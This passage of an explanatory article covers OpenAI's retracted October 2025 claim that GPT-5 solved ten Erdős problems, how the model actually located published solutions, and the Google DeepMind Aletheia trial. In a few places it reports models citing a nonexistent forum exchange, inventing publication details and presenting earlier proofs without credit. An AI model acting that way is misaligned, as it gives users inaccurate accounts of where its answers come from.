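# OpenAI's October 2025 Erdős problems claim and the checking of its May 2026 unit distance disproof

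## Erdős problems and what "open" means on the list

An Erdős problem is a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found published papers that already contained the solutions, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported, and the post has since disappeared. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős put forward in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time the company published the proof, along with a companion paper in which nine outside mathematicians discussed it. How to assess both claims depends largely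 on what it means to call an Erdős problem "open".

### Erdős and his prizes

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers, many of them in number theory (the study of whole numbers) and combinatorics (roughly, the study of finite arrangements and how to count them). According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, stayed with friends, and posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He often promised money to the first person to answer a question.

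Erdős offered $5,000 for an answer to one question, according to Erdős Problems, the website that collects the problems he posed. If the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers (1/n for each n in the set) add up to infinity, must the set contain evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every length? The claim that it must is a conjecture, a statement that a mathematician believes is true but nobody has yet proved. A proof would have to cover every such set, so checking a million of them would not be enough. To disprove the conjecture, it would be enough to find one counterexample, a set whose reciprocals add up to infinity but which has no evenly spaced runs beyond some length. Even the case of runs of three was hard, and the mathematicians Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask settled it only in 2020.

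Erdős offered a token $10 or $25 for some problems, while those he considered important or difficult could bring thousands of dollars. Most problems have no known prize. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Alexeev counted about 100 that did, when the website had more than 1,100 entries. Bloom, who runs the website, says the amount is in many cases a reasonable measure of how interesting or difficult Erdős found a problem, but adds that Erdős sometimes named different amounts for the same problem. The Combinatorics Foundation promises on its *Erdős Problems* page to honour the prizes, provided that Erdős documented the offer in one of his own publications.

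A prize, however, reflects only Erdős's opinion when he offered it, and later judgements have sometimes differed. In 2026 Bloom chose 68 open problems that he thought the most interesting and difficult, for a test that he and Adamczewski describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The selection includes many problems with large prizes and many with none, and it omits some for which Erdős offered large sums.

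Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes Erdős problems as ranging from minor curiosities to central questions of number theory and combinatorics. Some have occupied whole subfields for decades, while others received almost no attention after Erdős wrote them down. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the name is misleading because it sounds like "Millennium Prize Problem", which refers to a handful of questions that are all famous and hard. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that someone has solved "an Erdős problem" unless they know which one.

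### The website

Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began gathering the problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved and which had been forgotten. An older site, which students of the mathematician Fan Chung launched in 2010, covered only graph theory and held 170 problems, according to the slides *The problem solving legacy of Paul Erdos*. Bloom meant his list for his own use and put it online so that he could reach it from anywhere. The site started with a couple of hundred entries and used code that ChatGPT had written for him. Alexeev dates the site, erdosproblems.com, to around May 2023; other accounts put it as late as early 2024.

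Erdős was sometimes vague, so Bloom had to decide which version of a question was sensible. He also reworded many questions on the site to make them easier to read, and left out those that make sense only at the end of a long technical paper. He readily says that the selection reflects his own tastes.

In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section to each entry, and a community quickly formed. Professional mathematicians, among them Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, worked through arguments with hobbyists. On 31 October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. That count comes from Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI and Harvard, who wrote the sections on Erdős problems in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues' *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Weil also co-authored the report.

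The number of open problems is a poor measure of progress, because Bloom keeps adding new entries. According to the tracking page *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the database held 1,221 problems by 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved and 645 unresolved. In a year, the number of resolved problems had risen by about 156, while the number of open ones had fallen by only 40.

A change from "open" to "solved" also does not always mean that the proof is new. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed status in this way. Quanta Magazine notes that some of the solutions were years old, and the status changed because someone had found or confirmed the proof. Anyone who followed the site before October 2025 could have seen that a problem listed as open might already have a published solution.

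### What "listed as open" means

By December 2025, the entries marked open on Erdős Problems carried a disclaimer that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that literature unknown to the owner may partly or completely solve the problem. In his answers to frequently asked questions, Bloom warns, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". He had told Weil in October that a problem is open on the site if he has not seen a paper that solves it.

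A problem is "listed as open" when Bloom, who maintains the list, knows of no paper with a solution. Sawhney and Sellke wrote that, in practice, the label roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Their definition adds a search, but the standard is still modest, because one person is enough, the label does not record how long that person looked, and nobody need have tried to solve the problem.

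Sawhney had experienced this himself with Problem 490. The problem concerns two sets of whole numbers, A and B, with no member larger than N, where multiplying every member of A by every member of B never gives the same product twice. For instance, A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {5, 7} give the products 5, 7, 10, 14, 15 and 21. Erdős conjectured that the size of A times the size of B is at most some constant times N²/log N. Only the constant in this bound could be improved, because if A consists of all the numbers up to N/2 and B of all the primes between N/2 and N, the products are all different and the two sizes multiply to roughly N²/(4 log N).

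As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on this question and recommended it to other students as a beautiful one, unaware that it had been solved. He eventually found a 1976 paper in which Endre Szemerédi had proved the conjecture. Its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", mentions neither products nor sets of integers, so a title search for those terms would miss it. Searching for the number 490 would not help either, because the numbering began with Bloom's website and no older paper uses it. Erdős knew of the proof, and specialists in the 1970s could have known of it too. Choi, reviewing a 1972 conference paper by Erdős for the reviewing journal *Zentralblatt MATH*, singled out this conjecture as one that Szemerédi had recently settled.

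Calling a problem unsolved ordinarily means that no solution exists in any journal, in any language, under any name. No one can confirm this directly, but a careful search that finds nothing is evidence for it. After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began posting such evidence on the site, reporting that GPT-5 and other models had searched for a solution to a given problem without finding one. Sawhney and Sellke aptly call these reports a "soft certificate". In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind tried an AI system on the problems then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest and most arduous step was finding out whether the correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the question Erdős had meant. At one stage the team counted nine solutions as new. After a closer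 look and private consultation with outside experts, five remained, and the team describes even its final classification as an upper bound on novelty.

Even a truly unsolved problem may not have resisted serious effort, because it may be that no one ever worked on it. The unit distance conjecture, Problem 90 on the site, had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results before 2026, but many other entries had no such history. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems their system dealt with had remained listed as open through obscurity rather than difficulty, and that the right expert could have solved any of the ones it answered. Visitors to the site can mark a problem as looking difficult, but few seem to do so. In December 2025 nobody had marked Problem 143 that way, although Erdős had offered $500 for it.

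The line between open and solved is also sometimes unclear for ordinary mathematical reasons. Some entries are "falsifiable", meaning a finite computation could disprove the conjecture if it is false, and some are "decidable", meaning only a finite computation remains, though it may be far too long for any computer to carry out. In an online thread that Huschenbeth started in 2026, *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, Bloom explained that anyone can help update the detailed status through a shared database, while he sets the red or green colour of each entry by hand. He said that when a proof covers all sufficiently large numbers and leaves a finite check, whether the problem counts as solved is partly a matter of taste.

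### Why AI companies took up the list

Before Bloom's website, the problems were scattered across Erdős's papers, and a company that wanted to test a model on them would first have had to collect them. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the laboratories saw that the single repository could serve as a benchmark, a standard test for measuring their systems. The subject matter also suited large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which have done better in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory than in most other branches of mathematics. The problems ranged widely in difficulty, so even a weak system had some chance of success. Alexeev also stresses that a lively community cared about the answers and discussed them in public.

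Many of the systems that people have tried on the list are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing, sometimes for many minutes or hours, before answering. This text is called the chain of thought. Researchers can read it for signs of where an answer came from, but only with limited confidence. Feng and colleagues checked their system's logs for three problems whose solutions were later found in older sources. They saw no sign of direct copying, but could not rule out that the system had learned the solutions during training.

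Open problems are also useful as a test because a model cannot have memorised a solution that was never published. Adamczewski and Bloom give this as a reason for building their benchmark on open problems. But a problem listed as open on the website may already have a published solution. The DeepMind team ran its system on 700 problems listed as open and ended with 13 meaningful correct answers, eight of them to problems that already had a solution in the literature.

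Bloom has objected to using the full list as a benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people had put into them. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them, and that AI solved them with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He describes three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, as famous problems in their fields and calls their solution by AI a watershed.

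When a person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step. By December 2025 volunteers and Google DeepMind had put the statements of about 240 Erdős problems into Lean, so some attempts could be checked without an expert reader. The program checks a proof only against the written statement, which may differ from the problem Erdős intended. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, worked overnight and produced a valid Lean proof for Problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections published in 1997. Alexeev, who had set the system running, found that Erdős had probably intended a different formulation, and Bloom's site has since changed the wording. The same kind of mismatch affected 50 of the 63 technically correct answers in the DeepMind trial. Lean also cannot check whether a proof is new, which still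 requires a literature search.

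## "Found solutions": the October 2025 posts and their correction

The October 2025 claim began with an accurate report about a single problem. One evening that month, Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's website and noticed Problem 339, which concerns writing whole numbers as sums of members of a given set. According to Scientific American, it seemed to him too straightforward to still be open. In the past he had searched Google until he found a published solution. This time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, "and then it just told me there was a reference".

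### From one problem to ten

Sébastien Bubeck, a former Microsoft vice president on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote on X that "gpt5-pro is superhuman at literature search" and that it had just solved Problem 339, listed as open, "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". The first "solved" means finding an existing solution, and the second means producing one. Nobody who read the whole sentence could think that GPT-5 had produced a new proof, although the beginning seems to claim one. eWeek printed the first "solved" in quotation marks, which makes the joke easier to see. The copies of the post in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, mirrored on frontpage, have no such marks.

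eWeek dates this post to 12 October, while Bubeck later called it his October 11 tweet. Both dates are correct. X builds the time of posting into the number that identifies each post, and this one went up at 01:17 on 12 October in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), when it was still the evening of 11 October in California.

Sawhney had meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from his academic position to work for OpenAI, and together they asked GPT-5 about the other open problems. At 16:42 UTC on Friday 17 October, Sellke reposted Bubeck's message and added that, after thousands of queries, "we found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open". He listed the problems by number and indicated that he was counting only the second of the two parts of Problem 883. He wrote that GPT-5 had also found "significant partial progress" on eleven more problems, which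 he and Sawhney had added to the website.

Unlike Bubeck, Sellke did not say outright that the solution was already in print, but a careful reader could infer it. Sellke began by saying that he and Sawhney had "pushed further on this", and "this" meant the literature search in Bubeck's post. The words "listed as open" were another hint, at least for people who knew how little Bloom's label implies.

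Kevin Weil then reposted Sellke's update with a comment. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* quotes him as writing that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had "made progress on 11 others". He added, "These have all been open for decades."

Weil posted on 17 October, both in UTC and in California, though some later accounts say 18 October. He must have posted between 16:42 UTC, when Sellke published the post he quoted, and 19:36 UTC, when he was already admitting his mistake. The later date may come from readers in East Asia, where it was 18 October by the time Sellke posted, or from the corrections, which continued into the 18th.

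Weil's most misleading change was to replace "listed as open", which describes the problems' status on a website, with "previously unsolved", which means that nobody had solved them. In Sellke's sentence "we" used GPT-5 as a tool, whereas in Weil's version GPT-5 acted alone. Sellke also wrote that GPT-5 had found partial progress, and Weil wrote that it had made progress. In November Bubeck and colleagues wrote that the partial results were already in the literature, and they counted ten of them. They listed the eleventh item on Sellke's list, Problem 1041, separately, as a correction of a misprint in the problem's statement.

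Weil himself added the sentence about decades, and it was wrong for at least one of the ten problems. Erdős and two co-authors posed Problem 1043 in a 1958 paper, and Pommerenke published a solution in 1961, so the problem was open for about three years. Bloom's website was also only about two years old, so it could not have listed any problem as open for decades.

Bloom replied on X soon after Weil's post, calling it "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil had said that GPT-5 found solutions, but Bloom wrote, "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems ...". He then explained what "open" means on his site.

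### Two meanings of "found"

Anyone who took Weil at his word, or who read Sellke's update as Weil did, was relying on an argument like this:

1. The ten problems were listed as open.
2. GPT-5 found solutions to them.
3. Therefore GPT-5 solved ten unsolved problems.

Statements 1 and 2 are true in the sense that Sellke intended. To infer statement 3 from them, a reader has to assume that a problem listed as open is unsolved and that finding a solution means devising one. Both assumptions were false for these ten problems. Each paper that GPT-5 found disproved the first assumption by showing that Bloom's list was out of date.

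To "find" a proof can mean to locate it or to devise it. If someone says that a mathematician found a proof, most listeners will suppose that she devised it, unless the speaker adds that she found it in a journal from 1961. Sellke's sentence about the ten problems is true only if "found" means "located", and the link to Bubeck's post settled the meaning.

Weil's sentence is false on either reading of "found". If it means "located", the solutions already existed, so the problems were not "previously unsolved". If it means "devised", the sentence is false because GPT-5 had not devised the solutions.

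One participant in the Hacker News discussion defended Weil's sentence on the grounds that the problems had previously been *marked* unsolved, and called his wording unclear "but far from incorrect". This reading adds a word that Weil did not write, and it does not fit his next sentence. If "unsolved" refers only to the label on Bloom's website, then "open for decades" must too, and the website was less than three years old. Another participant said more simply that problems with existing solutions were obviously not previously unsolved.

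### The corrections

Weil replied at 19:36 UTC, less than three hours after Sellke's update, that he had "actually misunderstood @MarkSellke's original post, embarrassingly enough". He still thought the result "very cool" but conceded that his were "not the right words". He said he would delete his own post because he believed he could no longer edit it.

Bubeck had also promoted the ten solutions in a post that Friday. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims of AI companies, criticises this post rather than Weil's in *Erdosgate*, and writes that 100,000 people viewed it. A participant on Hacker News recalled that Bubeck opened it by declaring that an AI revolution in science had "officially begun". Bubeck deleted the post the next day and apologised, but maintained that people had misunderstood him. In the Fortune article *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve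 famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) also mentions apologies from OpenAI staff who had amplified Weil's claim.

The following week Bubeck published a longer explanation, and Marcus quotes its beginning and end. Bubeck conceded that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion". He wrote that he had been excited about how tools like GPT-5 help researchers "navigate, connect, and understand our existing body of knowledge", not about AI systems discovering new results on their own. He also said that his remark about GPT-5 solving a problem by realising that it was already solved was "obviously meant as tongue-in-cheek", but that a more serious tone was now needed. This is a fair defence of his first post, which needed little defence, but it does not explain why he wrote so loosely about the ten problems six days later.

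By 20 November the researchers had adopted clearer wording. The report by Bubeck and colleagues describes the work as "Locating previously published solutions to 10 problems not previously marked as known". This rules out the mistaken reading by specifying that the solutions were already published and only the website's marking was out of date. The report also places the search in a chapter on literature search and new results in a different chapter.

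### Reactions from competitors

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied to Weil, "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote, "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on Shakespeare's phrase about a man blown up by his own bomb, or "petard". He meant that OpenAI had fallen for its own publicity.

Both men worked for OpenAI's competitors and stood to gain from its embarrassment. That does not make them wrong, but they contributed no evidence of their own. The evidence came from Bloom, who worked for neither company, had written the label that Weil misread, and could say exactly what GPT-5 had added to his list. He was also more generous than they were, calling GPT-5's ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough" that there was "no need to describe it as something it's not".

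Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the AI company Hyperbolic Labs, asked for "better peer review" of claims that AI had made discoveries in science or mathematics. Weil and Sellke worked for the same company, and one question to Sellke would have cleared up the misunderstanding before Weil posted. Google DeepMind's researchers had the same difficulty with Bloom's list two months later, but they caught their errors before publishing.

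### Whether the ambiguity was deliberate

The Decoder, an AI news site, argued that Bubeck "knew what GPT-5 actually contributed, but still used the ambiguous phrase". He did know, because he had explained it in his post about Problem 339. He could have avoided the ambiguity by adding "published" before "solutions".

Marcus did not believe Bubeck's explanation at all. He quotes a friend who compared the affair to telling your girlfriend that you "figured out" a problem when you merely googled it. He also recalls that in 2019 OpenAI announced that its robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube. He considered that claim misleading and says the company refused to correct it. The precedent gives some reason for suspicion, but in 2025 Weil admitted the error within hours and both men deleted their posts.

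The best evidence that Bubeck did not deliberately deceive people is that the deception would have been easy to expose. He had already told the public what GPT-5 was doing. Sellke had published the numbers of all ten problems, and each had a page on a website where mathematicians were discussing it daily, so anyone could check the claim and Bloom was bound to notice. But this shows only that Bubeck had little to gain by misleading people, and he may not have cared enough whether they misunderstood. The evidence seems to show, at most, that he was careless about a claim he knew readers could easily misread.

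Weil's wording, by contrast, was unambiguous. Someone who wanted to impress readers but keep an excuse would have copied Sellke's "listed as open", which was literally true. Weil replaced it with a phrase that was false on any reading. This fits his explanation that he had misunderstood Sellke, an embarrassing admission for a vice president for science. Even if the mistake was honest, it may have been negligent. One Hacker News commenter observed that solving unsolved Erdős problems would have been such a big deal that Weil probably should have double-checked.

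Others in that discussion argued that the posts were clear in context. When a user on X reposts a message that contains a repost, readers see only the message directly below the new comment, so people who came across Weil's post saw Sellke's update but not Bubeck's remark about literature search. On this account, Weil had the whole exchange in mind and forgot that his readers had not seen all of it.

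Weil's statement contradicts this. He said that he had misunderstood Sellke, not that he had understood him and left out the background. His mistake also weakens the defence of his colleagues. If an OpenAI vice president could read Sellke's update and believe that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, the context did not make the meaning clear enough for a general audience.

One participant argued that OpenAI could have no serious effort to solve open problems in mathematics, since otherwise it would have checked this kind of announcement. Another rightly called that a non sequitur, because a careless post by an executive reveals something about how a company handles its announcements but very little about what its research teams are working on.

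### How the press described it

News outlets mostly got the central correction right, reporting that GPT-5 had found existing solutions, but several made new mistakes in the details. The Decoder quoted Bloom as calling the claim a "misinterpretation", whereas eWeek, Fortune and Sherwood News all have "misrepresentation". The difference matters in a dispute over fault, because a misrepresentation is the speaker's error and a misinterpretation can be the reader's. eWeek repeated one of Weil's errors when it paraphrased Sellke as saying that GPT-5 had "made" partial progress on eleven problems.

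In Fortune, Nusca clearly explained the order of events and said GPT-5 had done a fantastic job of discovering "likely solutions" that someone else had worked out. "Likely" is too cautious, because the papers had been in print for years and Sawhney and Sellke had read and checked them. Nusca was otherwise fair in describing GPT-5 as a better search engine but not the next Carl Friedrich Gauss.

TechCrunch collected the rivals' reactions, and Landymore repeated them in a harsher Futurism article, *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. Landymore called the breakthrough "bogus" and concluded that all ChatGPT seemed to have done was "copy someone else's homework". Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its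 own". Bloomberg later marked the column as corrected, but it still contains that sentence.

Both descriptions blame GPT-5 for something Weil did. Sawhney and Sellke had asked it to search for published solutions, and it responded with references to the papers rather than presenting the answers as its own. Weil suggested that the work was GPT-5's only after the search was over.

Bubeck and colleagues report, as a cautionary tale, another case in which GPT-5 did make the mistake that Olson described. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it gave them an elegant and correct proof of one half of the answer without naming a source. They believed the proof was new until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same argument nearly three years earlier.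 In October, by contrast, GPT-5 had supplied the references, and the error arose when Weil described what it had found.

Bloom still thought the search itself was worthwhile. In early 2026 he told Metz of the New York Times that what GPT-5 had been able to do was "surprising and useful", and that he would never have found one of the papers, which was in German, on his own (*AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*).

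## How GPT-5 located the ten published solutions

The German paper turned up in a search covering every problem listed as open on Bloom's site. Sawhney and Sellke described the search in the November 2025 report by Bubeck and colleagues, along with one problem to which GPT-5 had contributed a new idea.

### The search

For each problem, Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it. They told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, even though the page labeled the problem "open". The prompt included no hints specific to the problem, such as which field a solution might be in or who might have written it.

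The two mathematicians ran some queries in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and others through OpenAI's programming interface and internal tools, which let them run many in parallel. GPT-5 filtered the responses, and the mathematicians then checked references by hand. They expected that anyone could have got similar results for a single problem using ChatGPT alone.

Bubeck and colleagues describe the references as generally accurate and easy to verify. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. This is hard to weigh because they do not say how many candidate references they looked at or rejected.

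The ten problems with published solutions were 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (second part), 903, 1043 and 1079. The same search produced the ten partial results and the corrected misprint. It found complete solutions to roughly one in seventy of the problems then listed as open.

A mathematician looking for an old result usually follows long chains of references or tries to guess the phrase its author used. GPT-5 could instead start from the statement of the problem. The amount of mathematics it then had to do varied considerably, as four of the cases show.

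### From looking up to working out

Problem 339 required the least work, because GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first query, from a screenshot. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers. A set is a basis of order r if every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r of its members. The squares are a basis of order four, because every whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Erdős and his co-author Ronald Graham asked whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r *different* members must always make up a non-vanishing share of all numbers. Their question appeared in a 100-page paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, and a person would have needed a very long time to sort through them. A copy of the website's entry, *Problem #339*, credits Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne with proving that the answer is yes.

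Problem 1043 took more reading. It concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether there must be a direction from which this region looks no more than 2 units wide. For the polynomial z, the region is a disc of radius 1, which is exactly 2 units wide from every direction. Pommerenke showed that the answer is no by finding a region, based on a five-pointed star, that is more than 2.386 units wide from every direction.

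Pommerenke mentioned this in a brief remark between two theorems of his 1961 paper, calling the question only "Problem 10a". Even the reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, overlooked it. Most of the argument was in his earlier German paper, and GPT-5 translated and explained its proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them.

The solution to Problem 515 was hard to find because it uses different terms from the problem. The problem asks whether, for every entire function f that isn't a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every positive λ. Entire functions are those differentiable at every point of the complex plane. The solution is in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. It covers integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of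 any circle is at most its average around the circle. (Bubeck and colleagues state this inequality backwards, but the error doesn't affect the rest of their account.) If F is λ times the logarithm of |f|, then F is subharmonic and e^(−F) equals 1/|f|^λ.

The logarithm of |f| goes to minus infinity wherever f is zero, and some definitions of "subharmonic" do not allow that. GPT-5 pointed out passages that made clear the 1984 definition allows it. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

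For Problem 750, GPT-5 supplied a missing step. The version that Sawhney and Sellke discuss requires a graph (a network of points joined by lines) that needs infinitely many colours if joined points are to have different colours. Any m of its points must also include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no lines among them, for a fixed small ε. In 1982, Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi proved that there is a graph that needs infinitely many colours and in which any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two sides, with no lines inside either side. GPT-5 observed that the larger side must contain at least half of these points, or (1/2 − ε/2)m, which is enough. Bubeck and colleagues count this as partial progress on Problem 750, not as one of the ten solutions.

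They conclude that finding such papers required "a genuine understanding of mathematics". Matching words, at least, would not have been enough for Problems 515 and 750, where GPT-5 had to recognise that one statement implies another. But the steps it added were short, and a specialist with the right paper open would probably have made them without comment. All the theorems except the one for Problem 339 were decades old. Bloom said in October that GPT-5 had found references, and that description still fits.

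### A new idea for Problem 848

Problem 848 really was open. It concerns sets of whole numbers up to N in which ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for any members a and b, including when a = b. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 (7, 32, 57 and so on) form such a set, because ab + 1 is always a multiple of 25. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 is 225. These numbers make up 4 per cent of all whole numbers. Erdős asked whether any such set can be larger than this one when N is large.

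Wouter van Doorn, a hobbyist who posts on Bloom's site, had started from the case a = b. The value a² + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for only about 10.5 per cent of numbers a, so no such set can contain a larger share of the numbers. Sawhney then gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt based on a comment by another participant, Stijn Cambie. The prompt already suggested looking for a "stability-style" argument, which examines how far a large set can differ from the best known example.

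After 21 minutes the model suggested using a single stray member of the set to limit all the others, which nobody on the site had proposed. Remainder 18 works as well as remainder 7, since 18² + 1 is 13 × 25. Suppose the set contains a number b with neither remainder. For any a with remainder 7 or 18, ab + 1 is not a multiple of 25, so the square of some other prime must divide it, which happens much less often. This lowers the upper limit from 10.5 per cent to about 5.5.

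GPT-5 made many errors when it tried to go further, but the idea was sound. If b is even, ab + 1 is odd, so it cannot be divisible by 4, which lowers the limit to below 3.8 per cent. A set that reaches 4 per cent therefore has no even strays. Sawhney ruled out the remaining possibilities case by case, which completed the proof.

Bubeck and colleagues describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". The result was therefore not autonomous, because humans supplied mathematical ideas between the posing of the problem and the model's proof. This is also the only Erdős problem in their report on which GPT-5 did anything like what Weil had claimed for ten. Sawhney and Sellke add that the model tends to overrate existing methods and to miss obvious examples that rule out an approach. A plausible reason, they suggest, is that mathematicians seldom publish accounts of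 why an approach fails.

### A proof without its source

GPT-5 gave Guruswami and Gopalan an uncredited copy of Alon's proof in answer to a question that can be described with drawings. Each drawing has n points, with lines between some of them. A clique is a drawing that joins every pair within some group of points and nothing else. A parity check requires an even number of lines among certain chosen pairs. The question is how many checks are needed so that no clique passes them all. With three points, it is enough to check that the total number of lines is even, because the only cliques are a single line and a full triangle, which both have an odd number of lines.

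Choosing the checks at random shows that about n are sufficient. GPT-5 first gave faulty arguments that about n are also necessary. It even cited a nonexistent exchange on a question-and-answer site in which one of the two researchers had asked this question and received the answer n. When the researchers objected to another argument, GPT-5 produced Alon's proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then found a construction showing that this number is also sufficient, and therefore exact.

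Alon's paper also contained that answer. In response to a fresh query that began "Do you know anything about the following question?", GPT-5 Pro gave the answer and cited the theorem in Alon's paper by number. This was a single retry, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that Guruswami and Gopalan could have learned of the paper at the start by asking for references as well as a proof. Mathematicians later had to consider whether the unit distance proof also drew on uncredited ideas.

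### Problem 333

The November report warned readers to take special care with attribution. Five weeks later, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price announced an old result as new.

They had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. According to Quanta Magazine, they noticed that the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to treat the problems as easier than they were. This may help a model attempt a proof, but it doesn't establish whether one already exists. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333 on Bloom's site. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved fully autonomously and no human had resolved before.

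Problem 333 is about sets whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. Given such a set A, is there always a set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B, while the number of members of B up to N, divided by √N, also shrinks to zero? Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published the answer in a 1977 paper. According to the website's current entry, *Problem #333*, a theorem in that paper implies the answer is no, and Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked this.

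The connection between Problem 333 and *Bases for Sets of Integers* is easy to miss. In that paper, Erdős and Newman (1977) dealt mainly with finite sets and remarked that results for infinite ones generally follow "by the familiar process of condensation". Problem 333 concerns infinite sets, so even someone who had opened the paper might have had to work through that process themselves. Barreto admitted the mistake, said that he had now "fallen for this twice", and asked the site's members to put more effort into literature searches.

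### The DeepMind trial

Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, had located the 1977 paper before Barreto posted. Between 2 and 9 December, the team had run it on 700 problems listed as open, but they waited to publish until they had looked into each result. A language model checker narrowed the responses to 212. Human reviewers reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed.

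Thirteen responses correctly answered the question Erdős had meant. In the first version they posted, Feng and colleagues counted five of these as new and eight as already known. Van Doorn then noticed that the construction for Problem 935 was the same as one he had posted in November 2025 under a different problem, so the team moved it out of the new group in the revision of 5 February 2026.

| Outcome | Problems | Number |
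|---|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| New answer to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 | 2 |
| Solution that Aletheia devised and people later found in earlier work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Solution that Aletheia located in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

Nine of the 13 were therefore already known. The figures add up, but the study's opening summary is imprecise. It credits all nine old solutions to "identification of previous solutions", though Aletheia itself identified only five. It also counts four problems as solved by new work, though two of them were solved only in part. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) repeats that Aletheia autonomously solved four open Erdős problems, without mentioning the partial answers. The solution to Problem 652 follows directly from published results, and the team's experts thought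 that none of the four solutions would merit a research paper on its own.

The old solutions were in some unlikely places. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's Olympiad team. One commenter on a mathematics forum had called the question "too easy". A 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered Problem 1089 in a remark, though they seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. A manuscript already mentioned on Bloom's page for Problem 1105 answered half of that problem. Aletheia cited the manuscript with invented publication details.

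It is uncertain whether Aletheia itself devised the four solutions that people later traced to earlier sources. For Problem 935 the team has good evidence that it did, because van Doorn wrote his comment after the model's training data ended and the logs show no visit to the page. Feng and colleagues consider Problem 1089 a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model reproducing something from its training without attribution. The Bannais' 1981 paper does not appear in Aletheia's logs, but its sequel is cited there many times.

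They also point out that mathematicians today very rarely duplicate published work in this way. They explain this by the simplicity of the solutions, which would have attracted no notice if a person had written them. Other AI results on Bloom's list followed the same pattern. Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's January 2026 solution to Problem 728 a milestone, partly because nobody had found the result in the literature, whereas in most previous cases someone later had. People did find similar results with similar proofs.

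### What a failed search is worth

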